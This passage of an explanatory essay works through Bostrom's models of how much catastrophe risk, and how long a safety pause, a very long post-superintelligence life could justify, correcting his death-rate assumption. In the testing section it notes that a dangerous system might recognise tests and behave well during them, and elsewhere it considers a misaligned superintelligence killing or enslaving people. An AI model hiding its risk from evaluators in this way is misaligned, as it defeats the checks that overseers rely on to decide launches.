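| 0.5 | 22% | 6 times | 73% | 83% |
| 0.9 | 7% | 1.4 times | 23% | 30% |

At the curvature Bostrom uses, the thousandth year is worth a little less than half as much as the fiftieth, and the stakes remain large. If the curvature is above about 0.74, most of the value of a 1,400-year life comes in its first century, so the weak version fails even if the cure is certain to work.

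At γ = 1 and above, the formula gives immediate death an infinitely low value. A person with such a curve who counted only the years ahead would refuse any avoidable chance of immediate death, however long a life they might gain. Nobody is that cautious, and the problem disappears if the person also counts the years they have already lived. With γ = 2, a 30-year-old who counts those years and expects to live to 70 could accept a catastrophe probability of about 42% for the chance to live to 1,430. The prospect of living forever would raise that only to 43%. A curve this steep sets an upper limit on how much a life can be worth, so no number of extra years could make the stakes astronomical.

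The steepness of the curve is uncertain. Economists estimate it from choices about lives of ordinary length, and the same curve may not continue for a thousand years. Bostrom also tries an exponential curve, which does have a ceiling. If it applied directly to years of life with the setting he uses, even an endless life would be worth only about 250 years. The power curve in the formula above usually fits people's choices better, but the two curves are hardest to tell apart over short lives and differ most over very long ones.

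People's reaction to the coin flip suggests a γ above 0.26. At that value, someone should accept the gamble once the chance of doubling their life reaches 60%. Anyone who would still refuse at 90% must have a γ above 0.85, if the formula describes them. But they might also refuse because the extra years come at the end of life, several decades from now. A person who cares less about distant years will find the prize disappointing even if their γ is zero.

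### Caring less because it is later

Pure time preference gives later years less weight even if the person is sure to live to see them. At a rate of 3% a year, Bostrom's middle value, a year of life that begins *n* years from now counts for e^(−0.03*n*) of a year now. The present value of *T* certain years is

(1 − e^(−0.03*T*))/0.03.

If future years are discounted continuously at 3% a year, 40 years of life are worth 23.3 undiscounted years, and 1,400 years are worth 33.3. An endless life is also worth 33.3, because everything after the first few centuries counts for almost nothing. The thousandth year is worth about 1/2.4 trillionth as much as the fiftieth.

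At a 3% annual discount rate and with Bostrom's mortality hazards, remaining life is worth 32.6 discounted years with superintelligence and 18.2 without it. The highest acceptable probability of catastrophe is therefore 44%, compared with 97% without discounting. It is 61% at a discount rate of 1.5% and 32% at 5%. At 3%, about 95% of the value falls within the next hundred years, so the weak version fails. Even if the cure were certain, the weak version would hold only at a rate below about 0.6%.

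Pure time preference therefore removes the far-future stakes more thoroughly than boredom or any plausible curvature, even at a rate economists consider ordinary. But that rate may not be reasonable over such long periods. At 3% a year, endless agony that began 320 years from now would matter less to you than one day of the same agony today. Few people who expected to be alive in 320 years would endorse that.

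Discount rates inferred from everyday impatience also extrapolate badly. Bostrom mentions a swimmer who has decided to go in but hesitates at the edge of cold water. A constant discount rate would have to be around 50% a minute to explain the hesitation, and nobody would use that rate to plan a pension. A 3% rate drawn from choices over a few decades may be just as unreliable over a thousand years.

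A defender of pure time preference could answer that it is a taste, like preferring tea to coffee, and that caring less about the distant future is no mistake. If so, the preference determines how much a person has at stake now, but not how good a long life would be for them overall, since the thousandth year will be as vivid as any other when it comes. Someone planning for a whole population would also need a reason to impose the taste on people who don't share it.

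The effects of discounting and curvature overlap. Bostrom discounts the years first and then applies the curve to the total. Discounting at 3% reduces the longer life to 1.8 times the value of the shorter one, and a curvature of 0.26 then reduces this only a little further, to about 1.5 times. The added curvature lowers the highest acceptable probability of catastrophe from 44% to 35%. Discounting and curvature also affect how long it is worth waiting for safer AI.

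Even a person who discounts at 3% could want superintelligence very much, because some of the benefits would come soon. If life became twice as good immediately after a successful launch, the longer life would be worth 65 of today's years, compared with 18 without superintelligence. The highest acceptable probability of catastrophe would then rise to 72%. Nearly all of the added value would come within the next century.

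## How much AI risk could the chance of a very long life justify, and how long should one wait?

On the simplest assumptions, people who had to choose between superintelligence now and no superintelligence ever could accept a catastrophe probability of up to 97%. Fading memories, impatience and a dislike of gambles each lower that figure, but none of these calculations includes the option most people would want, which is to wait until superintelligence is safer. Waiting improves the odds of a successful launch, but some people will die before it happens.

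### An operation for a fatal condition

Critics of AI development often compare it to Russian roulette. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has made the comparison, and Tam Hunt and Roman Yampolskiy argued in a 2023 article that building superintelligence is riskier than the game. Bostrom prefers to compare it to heart surgery, because people can stay safe by refusing to play roulette but not by refusing surgery they need.

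He asks readers to imagine a patient with advanced coronary artery disease. Without bypass surgery, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a small but growing daily risk of death. Surgery carries a much larger risk on a single day, but if it goes well, the patient gains many years in better health. Whether to have the operation depends on how the patient feels about risk, how much they care about distant years and how much better they would feel afterwards. When to have it depends largely on whether a more skilful surgeon will soon be available. Similarly, safety research could make a later launch of superintelligence less dangerous than an early one.

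The analogy shows that refusing treatment has a downside. The comparison is weaker on urgency, because the heart patient has months to live, while the average person alive today has about four decades. The operation also endangers only someone who has agreed to it. Whether anyone may take such a risk on behalf of everyone is a separate question. Häggström calls the case for rushing ahead abhorrent under present circumstances.

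### Launch now or never

Let *x* be the probability that launching superintelligence immediately kills everyone. Launching gives each person 1,400 × (1 − *x*) expected years of life, and never launching gives 40. Launching therefore raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which means that *x* must be less than 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. At the one-in-six risk of Russian roulette, a launch would give about 1,170 expected years. At 99% it would give only 14, so it would be a bad bargain even for people who care about nobody but the living. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a worldwide ban, think doom is almost certain. If they are right about the risk, the model agrees with them that nobody should launch now.

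The threshold is much lower if superintelligence lengthens people's lives only a little. If it added 20 years, the condition would be (1 − *x*) × 60 > 40, and *x* would have to be below 33%. The partial cure that Efimov and colleagues modelled would give a 40-year-old about another century to live, which puts the threshold at about 60%.

Bostrom's general formula also allows for better years. If *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the mortality hazards before and after a successful launch, and *q*₀ and *q*₁ are the quality of a year of life before and after, launching raises quality-adjusted life expectancy when

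*x* < 1 − (*q*₀*m*₁)/(*q*₁*m*₀).

If people gain only 20 years, doubling the quality of life raises the threshold from 33% to 67%, and a tenfold improvement raises it to 93%. The same improvements raise the 97% threshold only to 98.6% and 99.7%, because it is already close to 100%.

None of this makes 97% a risk worth taking. When a reader treated 97% as Bostrom's view of an acceptable risk, Bostrom replied that the model shows only that launching raises life expectancy at any risk up to that level, and that calling such a risk acceptable could be "highly misleading". A launch at that level would have a 97% chance of killing everyone, and the average remaining life stays above 40 years only because people would live so long in the other 3% of cases. Someone with the moderate impatience and caution described earlier would accept a risk of no more than about 35%. At the 97% threshold, launching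 is also barely better than never launching, so a person with any safer option would refuse a risk anywhere near it.

The model also treats catastrophe as no worse than death. One reader objected that a superintelligence might keep people alive in inescapable servitude, perhaps to whoever controlled it. If a failed launch led to 1,400 years as bad as the years after a successful launch would be good, the threshold would drop from 97% to 49%.

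On the other hand, a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone. Bostrom notes that *x* can stand for the expected share of people who die, so the tolerable probability of misalignment could be higher than the tolerable probability of catastrophe, perhaps even 100%. If misaligned AI killed half of humanity on average, launching an AI that was certain to be misaligned would count as a 50% risk. But the formula assumes every survivor gets 1,400 good years, which is optimistic if the AI doesn't share human aims.

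### Waiting for a better surgeon

In Bostrom's timing model, people choose when to launch superintelligence. In the model, superintelligence is ready to launch today. In reality it isn't, so "now" means as soon as someone could launch it. Each year of waiting cuts the probability of catastrophe by a fraction *g*, the safety progress rate. At *g* = 10%, a 50% risk falls to 45% after one year and 40.5% after two. In continuous time, a starting probability *p*₀ falls to *p*₀e^(−*rt*) after *t* years, where *r* = −ln(1 − *g*), or about 0.105 when *g* is 10%.

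While they wait, people die at a constant hazard *m*₀ of 1/40 a year, which gives them 40 more years on average. After a successful launch, their hazard drops to *m*₁ = 1/1,400. If the launch comes after *t* years, a person can expect to live

*E*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*))/*m*₁

more years. The part before the plus sign is the time they live before the launch, which is less than *t* on average because some people die during the wait. After the plus sign comes the chance that they are still alive at the launch, multiplied by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years they would then have. The table works this out for a starting risk of 50% and a safety progress rate of 10%.

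| Launch after | Chance of being alive at launch | Catastrophe probability at launch | Expected years of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| No wait | 100% | 50% | 700 |
| 5 years | 88% | 30% | 875 |
| 9.4 years | 79% | 19% | 910 |
| 15 years | 69% | 10% | 876 |
| 20 years | 61% | 6% | 813 |
| 40 years | 37% | 0.7% | 537 |

Waiting raises life expectancy at first because the gains from safer AI outweigh the deaths that occur in the meantime. After a little over nine years, the remaining AI risk is low enough that waiting longer lowers life expectancy. Even with a 40-year wait, life expectancy is more than 13 times the 40 years that people would have without superintelligence.

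To find the best date, suppose the catastrophe probability has reached *P* and people are deciding whether to wait a little longer. For each extra year, a person runs a risk *m*₀ of dying before the launch. That costs them the long life only if the launch would have succeeded, so the expected loss is *m*₀(1 − *P*)/*m*₁ years. In return, the launch becomes safer by *rP*, which is worth *rP*/*m*₁ years, and the person gets one more year of ordinary life. The losses and gains balance when

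*m*₀(1 − *P*)/*m*₁ = *rP*/*m*₁ + 1,

and solving for *P* gives

*P* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*).

People should wait while the risk is above this level and launch once it gets there. With Bostrom's hazards and 10% safety progress, the level is 0.0243/0.1304, or 18.6%. The best wait, *T*, is the time the risk takes to fall from *p*₀ to that level:

*T* = (1/*r*) ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)].

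If the starting risk is already below the level, the formula gives a negative waiting time, which means people should launch at once. A starting risk of 20% gives a wait of ln(1.074)/0.105, or about eight months, and one of 50% gives ln(2.684)/0.105, or about 9.4 years.

Both results match the table of best waits in the web version of Bostrom's paper, which covers 49 combinations of starting risk and safety progress. The formula reproduces all but one. For a 95% starting risk and 1% progress, Bostrom gives 14.3 years, which apparently repeats the neighbouring entry. A reader who rebuilt the table found that the figure should be about 31.4. The selection below uses the corrected figure and adds the risk level at which to launch.

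| Safety progress per year | Launch when risk falls to | Wait from 5% | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 80% | Wait from 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | none | none | none | none | none |
| 1% | 69% | none | none | none | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 19% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
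| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

The level equals 1 − *m*₁/*m*₀, the 97% threshold from the launch-or-never model, only when there is no safety progress and *r* is zero. If waiting cuts the risk by even 1% a year, people should wait until it falls to 69%.

The wait is longest when safety improves at a moderate pace. If researchers make almost no progress, waiting gains little, and if they make very fast progress, a short wait is enough. For a starting risk of 50%, the longest wait in the model is about 9.6 years, at a progress rate of about 7.5%.

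As long as safety progress continues, each year of waiting brings the launch a year closer, because the risk falls while the risk level at which to launch stays the same. This holds even if the people alive next year also have 40 years left on average, which one reader worried would keep the recommended wait the same every year, so that the launch never came.

The best launch date is also less precise than the formula makes it seem. With a 20% starting risk and 10% progress, launching immediately gives 1,120 expected years, and waiting the recommended eight months gives 1,121. A reader who added some concern for future generations to the model calculated that people could wait 11 years in this case and still expect about 1,008 years, about a tenth fewer than with the recommended wait. The risk at launch would have fallen to about 6%.

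### Why a million years barely shortens the wait

Another reader complained that Bostrom seemed to have chosen the 1,400-year figure to produce interesting tables, and that a million or a billion years would have led to immediate launch in all but extreme cases. Bostrom conceded that he had picked the number "somewhat arbitrarily", but pointed out that his more elaborate models don't recommend launching immediately even if people could live for a billion years. The basic model doesn't either, though he didn't mention this.

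With 10% safety progress, a life expectancy of a million years raises the risk level at which to launch from 18.6% to 19.2%. The level can't go much higher, because *m*₁ is already close to zero and the formula approaches *m*₀/(*m*₀ + *r*). The risk takes about three months to fall from 19.2% to 18.6%, so the wait shortens by about three months, whether it was one year or fifteen.

| Life expectancy after a successful launch | Launch when risk falls to | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% |
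|---|---|---|---|
| 60 years | 6.4% | 10.8 years | 19.5 years |
| 150 years | 14.1% | 3.3 years | 12.0 years |
| 1,400 years | 18.6% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 1 million years | 19.2% | 5 months | 9.1 years |
| No limit | 19.2% | 5 months | 9.1 years |

Suppose someone has to cross a frozen lake to collect an inheritance, and the ice is getting thicker every day. They should wait for safer ice, but not so long that they are likely to die of something else first. Once the inheritance is large enough to be worth the trip, its size doesn't affect the best day to go. The person loses all of it whether they drown on the way or die at home, so a larger inheritance increases both losses in the same proportion.

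A person who dies during the wait and a person who dies in the launch both lose the whole of the long life. When that life is very long, the best launch date is the one that gives people the greatest chance of being alive afterwards. Only the ordinary years before the launch make the best wait depend on lifespan, and they matter less as the long life gets longer. Bostrom finds the same pattern for quality of life. Once life after the launch is much better than life now, making it 1,000 or 10,000 times as good changes the best date little.

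Lifespan affects the wait more when safety improves slowly, because the risk then takes longer to fall from the level acceptable for one lifespan to the level acceptable for the other. At 1% progress, going from 1,400 to a million years shortens the wait by almost three years, which is still a small change for a life about 700 times as long.

This makes the dispute between the weak and strong versions of prudential longtermism nearly irrelevant to timing. Someone who expects uploading to give them a million years and someone who expects 1,400 years in a healthy body should want superintelligence at almost the same time, if they agree about the risks. Doubts about a very long life matter only if they reduce its value to that of a few ordinary lifetimes. If ageing proved so hard to treat that superintelligence gave people only 150 years, the best wait from a 20% risk would be more than three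 years. If it gave them 60, the best wait would be nearly 11 years.

### What a year of waiting costs

Since the size of the prize matters so little, the best wait depends mainly on how fast safety improves and how fast people die. Nobody has a reliable measure of safety progress, but countries do count deaths. Bostrom puts them at 170,000 a day, which is about 62 million a year, or 0.76% of 8.2 billion people. The hazard of 1/40 in his timing model would mean that 2.5% die each year, or about 200 million people.

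Bostrom derives the 1/40 from life expectancy. Global life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median person is a little over 30, so he rounds the difference to 40 years and assumes a constant death rate that gives that average. The average is reasonable, but a constant rate gets the timing of the deaths wrong. It gives every survivor the same risk of dying from the first day, whereas most people now living are young and will die decades from now. The population's risk grows over time, like that of the heart patient in the surgery analogy.

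Americans in their early seventies face a hazard of about 2.5%. Using that figure for everyone makes each year of delay look more than three times as deadly as it is.

Suppose the probability of catastrophe is 20% and a year of safety work would cut it to 18%. With 8.2 billion people alive, that reduction would save 164 million expected lives. At the death rate Bostrom assumes, about 200 million people would die during the year, and an immediate launch, with its 80% chance of success, would have saved about 160 million of them. The lives saved and lost by waiting nearly cancel out, which explains why the optimal wait in the model is only eight months. At the actual death rate, 62 million people would die during the year, and an immediate launch would have saved about 50 million of them. The year of safety work would then save more than three times as many people as the delay would lose.

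If only people alive today count, one percentage point of catastrophe probability is equivalent to 82 million lives. A year's delay is then worthwhile if it lowers that probability by more than about three-quarters of a percentage point. A smaller reduction is enough if the launch would probably have failed.

If *m*₀ is 0.0076 instead of 0.025, the risk level at which to launch drops from 18.6% to 6.1%. The wait from a 20% risk grows from eight months to 11 years, and the wait from a 50% risk doubles to 20 years. But 0.0076 goes too far in the other direction, because a constant hazard of 0.76% would give people an average of 132 more years, which nobody expects without new medicine. As people now alive get older, a growing share of them will die each year, so each further year of waiting does them more harm.

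A more realistic version starts the hazard at 0.76% and lets it grow by about 3.7% a year, a rate chosen to keep the average remaining life at 40 years. The hazard then reaches 1.1% after ten years and 2.5% after about 32 years. The best date is still when the losses and gains from waiting balance, but *m*₀ now changes with time. The table uses 10% safety progress and 1,400 years of life after a successful launch.

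| Starting risk | Constant 2.5% death rate | Constant 0.76% death rate | Death rate starting at 0.76% and rising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | no wait | no wait | no wait |
| 10% | no wait | 4.7 years | 3.5 years |
| 20% | 8 months | 11.3 years | 8.3 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 20.0 years | 14.8 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 24.4 years | 18.2 years |

The right-hand column is the best guide, though a real forecast would use the ages of everyone alive today. It shows that the error matters most at moderate risks, where Bostrom's model recommends launching at once or within months. If the starting risk is 10%, people should wait three or four years, and if it is 20%, about eight years. Launching after only eight months in the 20% case would give them about an 81% chance of reaching the long life, compared with 85% if they waited the eight years. Among 8.2 billion people, that difference is about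 340 million lives.

At a 5% risk, the median in the survey of AI researchers that Greaves and MacAskill cite, launching immediately is still best unless safety improves by more than about 12% a year. If safety improves by 50% a year, then at the actual death rate it is best to launch once the risk has fallen to about 1%, so even a person who starts from a 5% risk should wait.

Bostrom could defend a higher annual risk of death by counting dangers that don't show up in ordinary death records, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. These would have to kill about 140 million people in an average year to bring the risk to 2.5%. Toby Ord's one-in-six estimate for the next hundred years covers all existential catastrophes, including permanent collapse as well as extinction, and he attributes much of it to AI. Even adding all of it to the death rate would raise the level of AI risk that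 could justify immediate launch only from about 6% to about 8%.

The correction doesn't change the 97% threshold, which depends only on how many years people have left on average. The best wait also still depends little on lifespan. With the rising death rate and a starting risk of 20%, raising the lifespan from 1,400 to a million years shortens the wait by about six months instead of three. The best waits are still years or a couple of decades, far shorter than the millions of years that total utilitarians could accept.

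A rising death rate, however, creates a problem that a constant one avoids. People who start from a 20% risk would plan to launch after about eight years, when many of them would be older and more likely to die soon. By then, hundreds of millions of children would have been born, and counting them would bring the average death rate back down. Planners who cared about everyone alive at that time would have less reason to hurry. They would still launch, but perhaps about three years later than the original planners wanted.

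No commenter on the web version of the paper noticed the gap between the two death rates. The closest criticism came from DaystarEld, who objected that Bostrom gives no probability to medicine extending lives without superintelligence. Bostrom acknowledges that an effective therapy against ageing would make the best launch date considerably later, but he never estimates how likely one is in the next 20 to 40 years. DaystarEld also thought the result fitted a person over 60 with cancer and no family better than it fitted everyone alive today. This criticism is more accurate than it may seem, because the model assigns a newborn the same chance of dying this year as someone in their seventies.

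The model overstates the harm of waiting because its death rate doesn't match today's death records and because, as DaystarEld objects, medicine might lower death rates in future. Bostrom warned readers not to fixate on his specific numbers, and he agreed in the comments that progress in longevity medicine or cryonics would make a later launch better for people alive today. He added that if people could somehow become safe both as individuals and as a civilisation, he thinks the person-affecting perspective would favour a much slower and more cautious pace.

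## What makes the best wait longer or shorter?

The basic timing model assumes that every future year is equally valuable, that safety improves at a steady rate and that nobody can find out how dangerous the system is. Bostrom relaxes these assumptions one at a time. Most of his variations keep the constant 2.5% yearly death rate, which overstates the risk of dying while waiting. The table therefore gives each result twice, once with his death rate and once with a rate that starts at today's 0.76% and rises as people now alive get older. Safety improves by 10% a year in every row.

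| Assumptions | Wait from 20% risk, constant 2.5% | Wait from 50% risk, constant 2.5% | Wait from 20% risk, rising rate | Wait from 50% risk, rising rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every year counts equally | 8 months | 9.4 years | 8.3 years | 14.8 years |
| 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 9.9 years | 16.4 years |
| 3% discount rate, life after launch twice as good | none | 6.7 years | 2.2 years | 10.0 years |
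| 3% discount rate, life after launch ten times as good | none | 4.1 years | none | 6.5 years |
| 3% discount rate, twice as good, each extra year worth less | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.3 years | 11.4 years |

The left-hand results are Bostrom's, and the right-hand ones apply his formulas to the rising death rate.

### Impatience, better years and caution

People who care less about later years should wait longer. At a 3% discount rate, the ordinary years that a failed launch would destroy make up a large part of what a person has at stake, so they want more safety first. With a discount rate ρ, the risk level at which to launch becomes

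*P* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + ρ + *r*),

where *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the death rates before and after launch and *r* is the rate of safety progress. At 3%, the level falls from 18.6% to 15.1%.

A higher discount rate lengthens the best wait most when safety improves slowly. With 1% progress a year and a 50% starting risk, the best wait is zero for people who don't discount, 3 years at a discount rate of 1.5%, 29 years at 3% and 56 years at 5%.

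Better years after the launch pull the other way, because each year of waiting also postpones them. If life becomes *k* times as good, the level is

*P* = [*m*₀ + ρ − (*m*₁ + ρ)/*k*]/(*m*₀ + ρ + *r*).

At a 3% discount rate, the level is 24.7% if life becomes twice as good and 32.4% if it becomes ten times as good. It can't exceed 34.3% however good life becomes, so someone who starts from a 50% risk should wait at least 3.6 years.

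Bostrom points out that if life improves enough after launch, discounting favours launching earlier instead of later, since impatient people don't want to postpone the better life. His formula puts the turning point at *k* = 1 + (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/*r*, so life has to become about 23% better with 10% safety progress and 3.4 times as good with 1% progress. In his tables, if life becomes twice as good, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% shortens the best wait from 7.7 to 5.7 years with 10% progress and a 50% initial risk. With 1% progress and an 80% initial risk, the same increase lengthens the wait from 22 to 31 years.

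The diminishing value of extra years makes people slightly more cautious. Across Bostrom's range of curvatures, the best wait is 7.7 to 9 years when the starting risk is 50% and life becomes twice as good. When the starting risk is 20% and safety improves by only 0.1% a year, the best wait is three days, an odd result that nobody should plan around. It arises because Bostrom's calculation counts only the years from today onwards, so the first few days of further life are worth far more than any later ones and are worth securing before taking the risk.

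### Why the real system matters

In Bostrom's basic model, someone could launch superintelligence today. His next model has two phases. Phase 1 lasts until a system is ready to launch, and Phase 2 is any deliberate pause between then and full use. In Phase 1, safety researchers can study only weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. In Phase 2, they can run the real system in confinement, raise its abilities slowly while looking for failures, and use it to speed up their work. Bostrom therefore expects safety research to progress quickly at the start of Phase 2, then slow as researchers solve the easier problems.

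He assumes that risk falls at 70% a year for the first 3.6 months, at 25% a year for the following year, at 5% or 10% a year for five more years, and at 2% a year after that. The table shows what each stage would be worth if the risk were 20% when the system arrived. It is based on a population of 8.2 billion and today's 62 million deaths a year.

| Stage of the pause | Risk at the end | Expected lives saved by a safer launch | Deaths during the stage |
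|---|---|---|---|
| First 3.6 months | 13.9% | 500 million | 19 million |
| Following year | 10.5% | 290 million | 62 million |
| Year after that, at 5% progress | 9.9% | 43 million | 62 million |

An immediate launch would save about 90% of the people who would otherwise die during the last stage of the pause, or 56 million. The extra safety gained in that stage would save only 43 million, so the best pause ends after 1.3 years. If safety progress in that stage were 10%, the extra safety would save 86 million, and the best pause would be longer.

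Bostrom's own version also includes the 3% discount rate, a doubling of quality of life and diminishing value. The table gives some of his best pauses, counted from the day the system is ready. The risks in the headings are for a launch today, before any Phase 1 progress.

| System ready | Yearly progress in Phase 1 and the third stage | 5% risk | 20% risk | 50% risk | 80% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
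| Now | 5% | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years |
| In 5 years | 10% | 1.5 months | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 3.0 years |
| In 20 years | 10% | none | none | 3.6 months | 3.6 months |

Most of these pauses last 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, the points at which Bostrom assumes progress slows. His finding that a pause should usually last months or a few years therefore depends heavily on his assumption that fast progress ends after 1.3 years. He offers the rates as an illustration and cites no measurements for them. If researchers needed three years to work through the easier problems, the best pause would be closer to three years.

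Bostrom then lets people shorten Phase 1 as well, and in many cases they should. Suppose the system would normally take ten years to build, safety improves by 5% a year until then, and a launch today would carry a 50% risk. The best plan in his model is to build the system immediately, pause for 1.3 years and launch. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". It brings the launch forward by ten years, but the risk at launch is 26%, compared with 16% after the full ten-year build and the same pause.

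The case for hurrying is weaker with a more realistic, rising death rate, which moves the best launch date in this example from 1.3 years from now to about six. Hurrying also helps only if the pause happens. If competition forced an immediate launch, people who had rushed through Phase 1 would face the full 50% risk.

### Letting tests decide

Bostrom's most elaborate model drops the assumption, used so far, that everyone knows the finished system's risk and only has to pick a date. The risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, which averages 50%, and nobody knows which it is. Researchers test the system each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth, and it fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk.

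Suppose they have just made the first such cut, which brings the average down to 40%. If the system passes, the very dangerous possibilities become less likely and the average falls to about 24%. If it fails, the average rises to about 64%. Whether to launch or keep working depends on the result, so the best plan is a rule for responding to evidence instead of a fixed date.

For a system that arrives after five years of 10% annual progress, the expected pause under this rule is about five months if the true risk was 1% at the start of Phase 2, and over five years if it was 95%. A fixed pause is the same length in both cases.

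Testing can make the average wait before launch longer or shorter. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, it lengthens the average pause from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, it shortens the pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the risk from 15.4% to 16.9%, because people no longer delay systems that keep passing the tests.

The gain in expected utility is under 4% in all eight scenarios. Bostrom attributes this partly to his assumption that tests are infrequent and can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. But his model is optimistic in one respect, because a dangerous system that could recognise a test and behave well during it would pass more often than the model assumes. Tests also help only if the people in charge are willing to delay a launch when the system fails.

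### Could people cure ageing first?

If medicine slowed ageing without superintelligence, fewer people would die during the wait. Bostrom gives the example of a treatment that would cut age-related decline by 90% within five years. Waiting 50 years to launch superintelligence would then lead to as many deaths as waiting less than ten years would today. Even before the treatment existed, a reliable prospect of it would give people more time.

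He also considers the opposite case, in which systems just short of superintelligence spread the ability to make biological weapons or help trigger a major war. He thinks a sudden rise in death rates around that time is more likely than a sudden fall. The table shows the pauses he finds best if the system were ready today and safety progress slowed to 5% a year after the first 1.3 years.

| Yearly death rate during the pause | Discount rate | 20% risk | 50% risk | 80% risk | 95% risk |
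|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 3% | 6.6 months | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 5.0 years |
| 1 in 40 | 3% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 6.3 years |
| 1 in 1,400 | 3% | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 18.0 years | 24.7 years |
| 1 in 1,400 | 1.5% | 5.1 years | 14.9 years | 33.8 years | 41.2 years |

People who had already stopped ageing would still launch eventually, because these figures assume that life after the launch is twice as good and that people are impatient for it. How long they should wait depends heavily on the discount rate. In the simpler model with 10% safety progress, starting from a 20% risk, they should wait about five years if they discount at 3% and 39 years if they don't discount at all. They would have no reason to launch if life afterwards were no better.

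Nobody can count on a cure, so the practical issue is how much the chance of one should affect the date. Let *h* be the yearly chance that medicine ends ageing without superintelligence. If a cure would reach everyone and let them wait until AI was safe, the launch level in the basic model becomes

*P* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r* + *h*).

A chance of a cure for ageing lengthens the best wait, as faster safety progress does, because a cure might arrive in any year of waiting and make the gamble unnecessary. With the rising death rate and a 20% starting risk, the best wait is 8.3 years with no chance of a cure, 8.9 years with a 1% yearly chance (about 18% over 20 years), and 12.7 years with a 10% yearly chance. Nothing in the present evidence on human ageing supports a yearly chance as high as 10%.

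A partial treatment would lengthen the best wait more than a small chance of a complete cure would. If a drug halved everyone's death rate from today, the best wait with a starting risk of 20% would grow from 8.3 to 13.3 years. Biologists might find such a drug long before they could end ageing, but no drug has yet come close to that effect in humans. Holding back superintelligence until medicine cures ageing is therefore a weak plan, though trying to cure ageing is reasonable during a wait that is worthwhile anyway.

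Biologists could use AI to develop longevity medicine without launching superintelligence. One reader of Bostrom's paper called the choice between superintelligence and no progress a false dichotomy, since specialised tools could deliver much of the benefit without general, autonomous systems. Bostrom accepts that AI short of superintelligence might speed up the work, and gives this as a further reason to pause as late as possible.

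Cryonics would also reduce the number of lives lost by waiting. If everyone who died were cryopreserved and doctors could later revive a fifth of them, about a fifth fewer lives would be lost. Bostrom thinks there is a fair chance that present methods already preserve people well enough, and may have done so for decades, but almost nobody signs up.

### Why the old and the young disagree

The best launch date depends partly on how long a person has left to live. In the basic model with 10% safety progress and a 50% starting risk, someone with nine years left should want an immediate launch, and someone with 60 years left should want to wait about 13 years.

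Those figures understate how long young people can wait, because they again assume a constant death rate. The table compares the basic formula with one in which the yearly death rate starts at 0.13%, the rate for a 30-year-old American, and rises by 7% with each year of age. This second formula gives roughly realistic lifespans.

| Age today | Average years left | Best wait, constant death rate | Best wait, death rate rising with age |
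|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50 | 11 years | 22 years |
| 50 | 32 | 8 years | 14 years |
| 70 | 17 | 3 years | 7 years |
| 80 | 12 | 1 year | 4 years |
| 90 | 7 | none | 9 months |

If people care only about their own survival, a 30-year-old should want to delay launch until the risk falls to about 5%, by which time most of today's 80-year-olds would be dead. An 80-year-old should want to launch while the risk is still about 34%. The averages in Bostrom's model don't show this conflict.

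Concern for relatives narrows the gap between the launch dates that older and younger people prefer. A grandmother may accept a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, and they may accept an earlier one for hers. Bostrom thinks the two effects roughly cancel out. People whose lives are hard also have reason to want an earlier launch, since they have less to lose if it fails and more to gain if it succeeds.

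Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worse off, as many theories of public policy do, would bring the best launch date forward, because sick, poor and elderly people gain most from an early launch and are least able to wait. For the old, this depends on the measure. Giving priority to people with the fewest years left favours the old and an earlier launch, while giving it to those who have lived the fewest years favours the young and a later one.

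Bostrom rejects the second measure with an example. A 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30 unless they get a treatment that would let them live to 50, and there is only one dose. He finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has a stronger claim just because he has lived for less time. On a third measure, total lifespan, the two have equal claims. In rich countries, this measure also supports moving faster, because today's children can expect to benefit from decades of medical progress that the old will miss.

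The argument for an early launch works only if the worse off get the therapy. If it reached only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires, a case one reader raised, average life expectancy would rise by about four hours, and almost any risk of catastrophe would be too high for the average person. Late arrival in poor countries matters more in practice, because many of the people whose urgent need justified the early launch would bear its risk and die before they could benefit.

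### What other models find

In *The AI Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2024) models a planner who decides how long to run an AI that makes everyone richer but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The best time to stop depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer.

Suppose the AI raises income by 10% a year, the yearly extinction risk is 1%, and people value a year of life at six times their current yearly spending. The planner should stop using the AI once a year of life is worth ten times yearly spending, because the expected loss from a 1% risk then equals the gain from 10% growth. If the value of money follows a logarithmic curve, this takes 40 years, during which income grows 55-fold and the total chance of extinction is about one in three. With a curvature of 2, extra income loses its value faster, and the planner should stop after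 four and a half years, at a total risk of about 4%.

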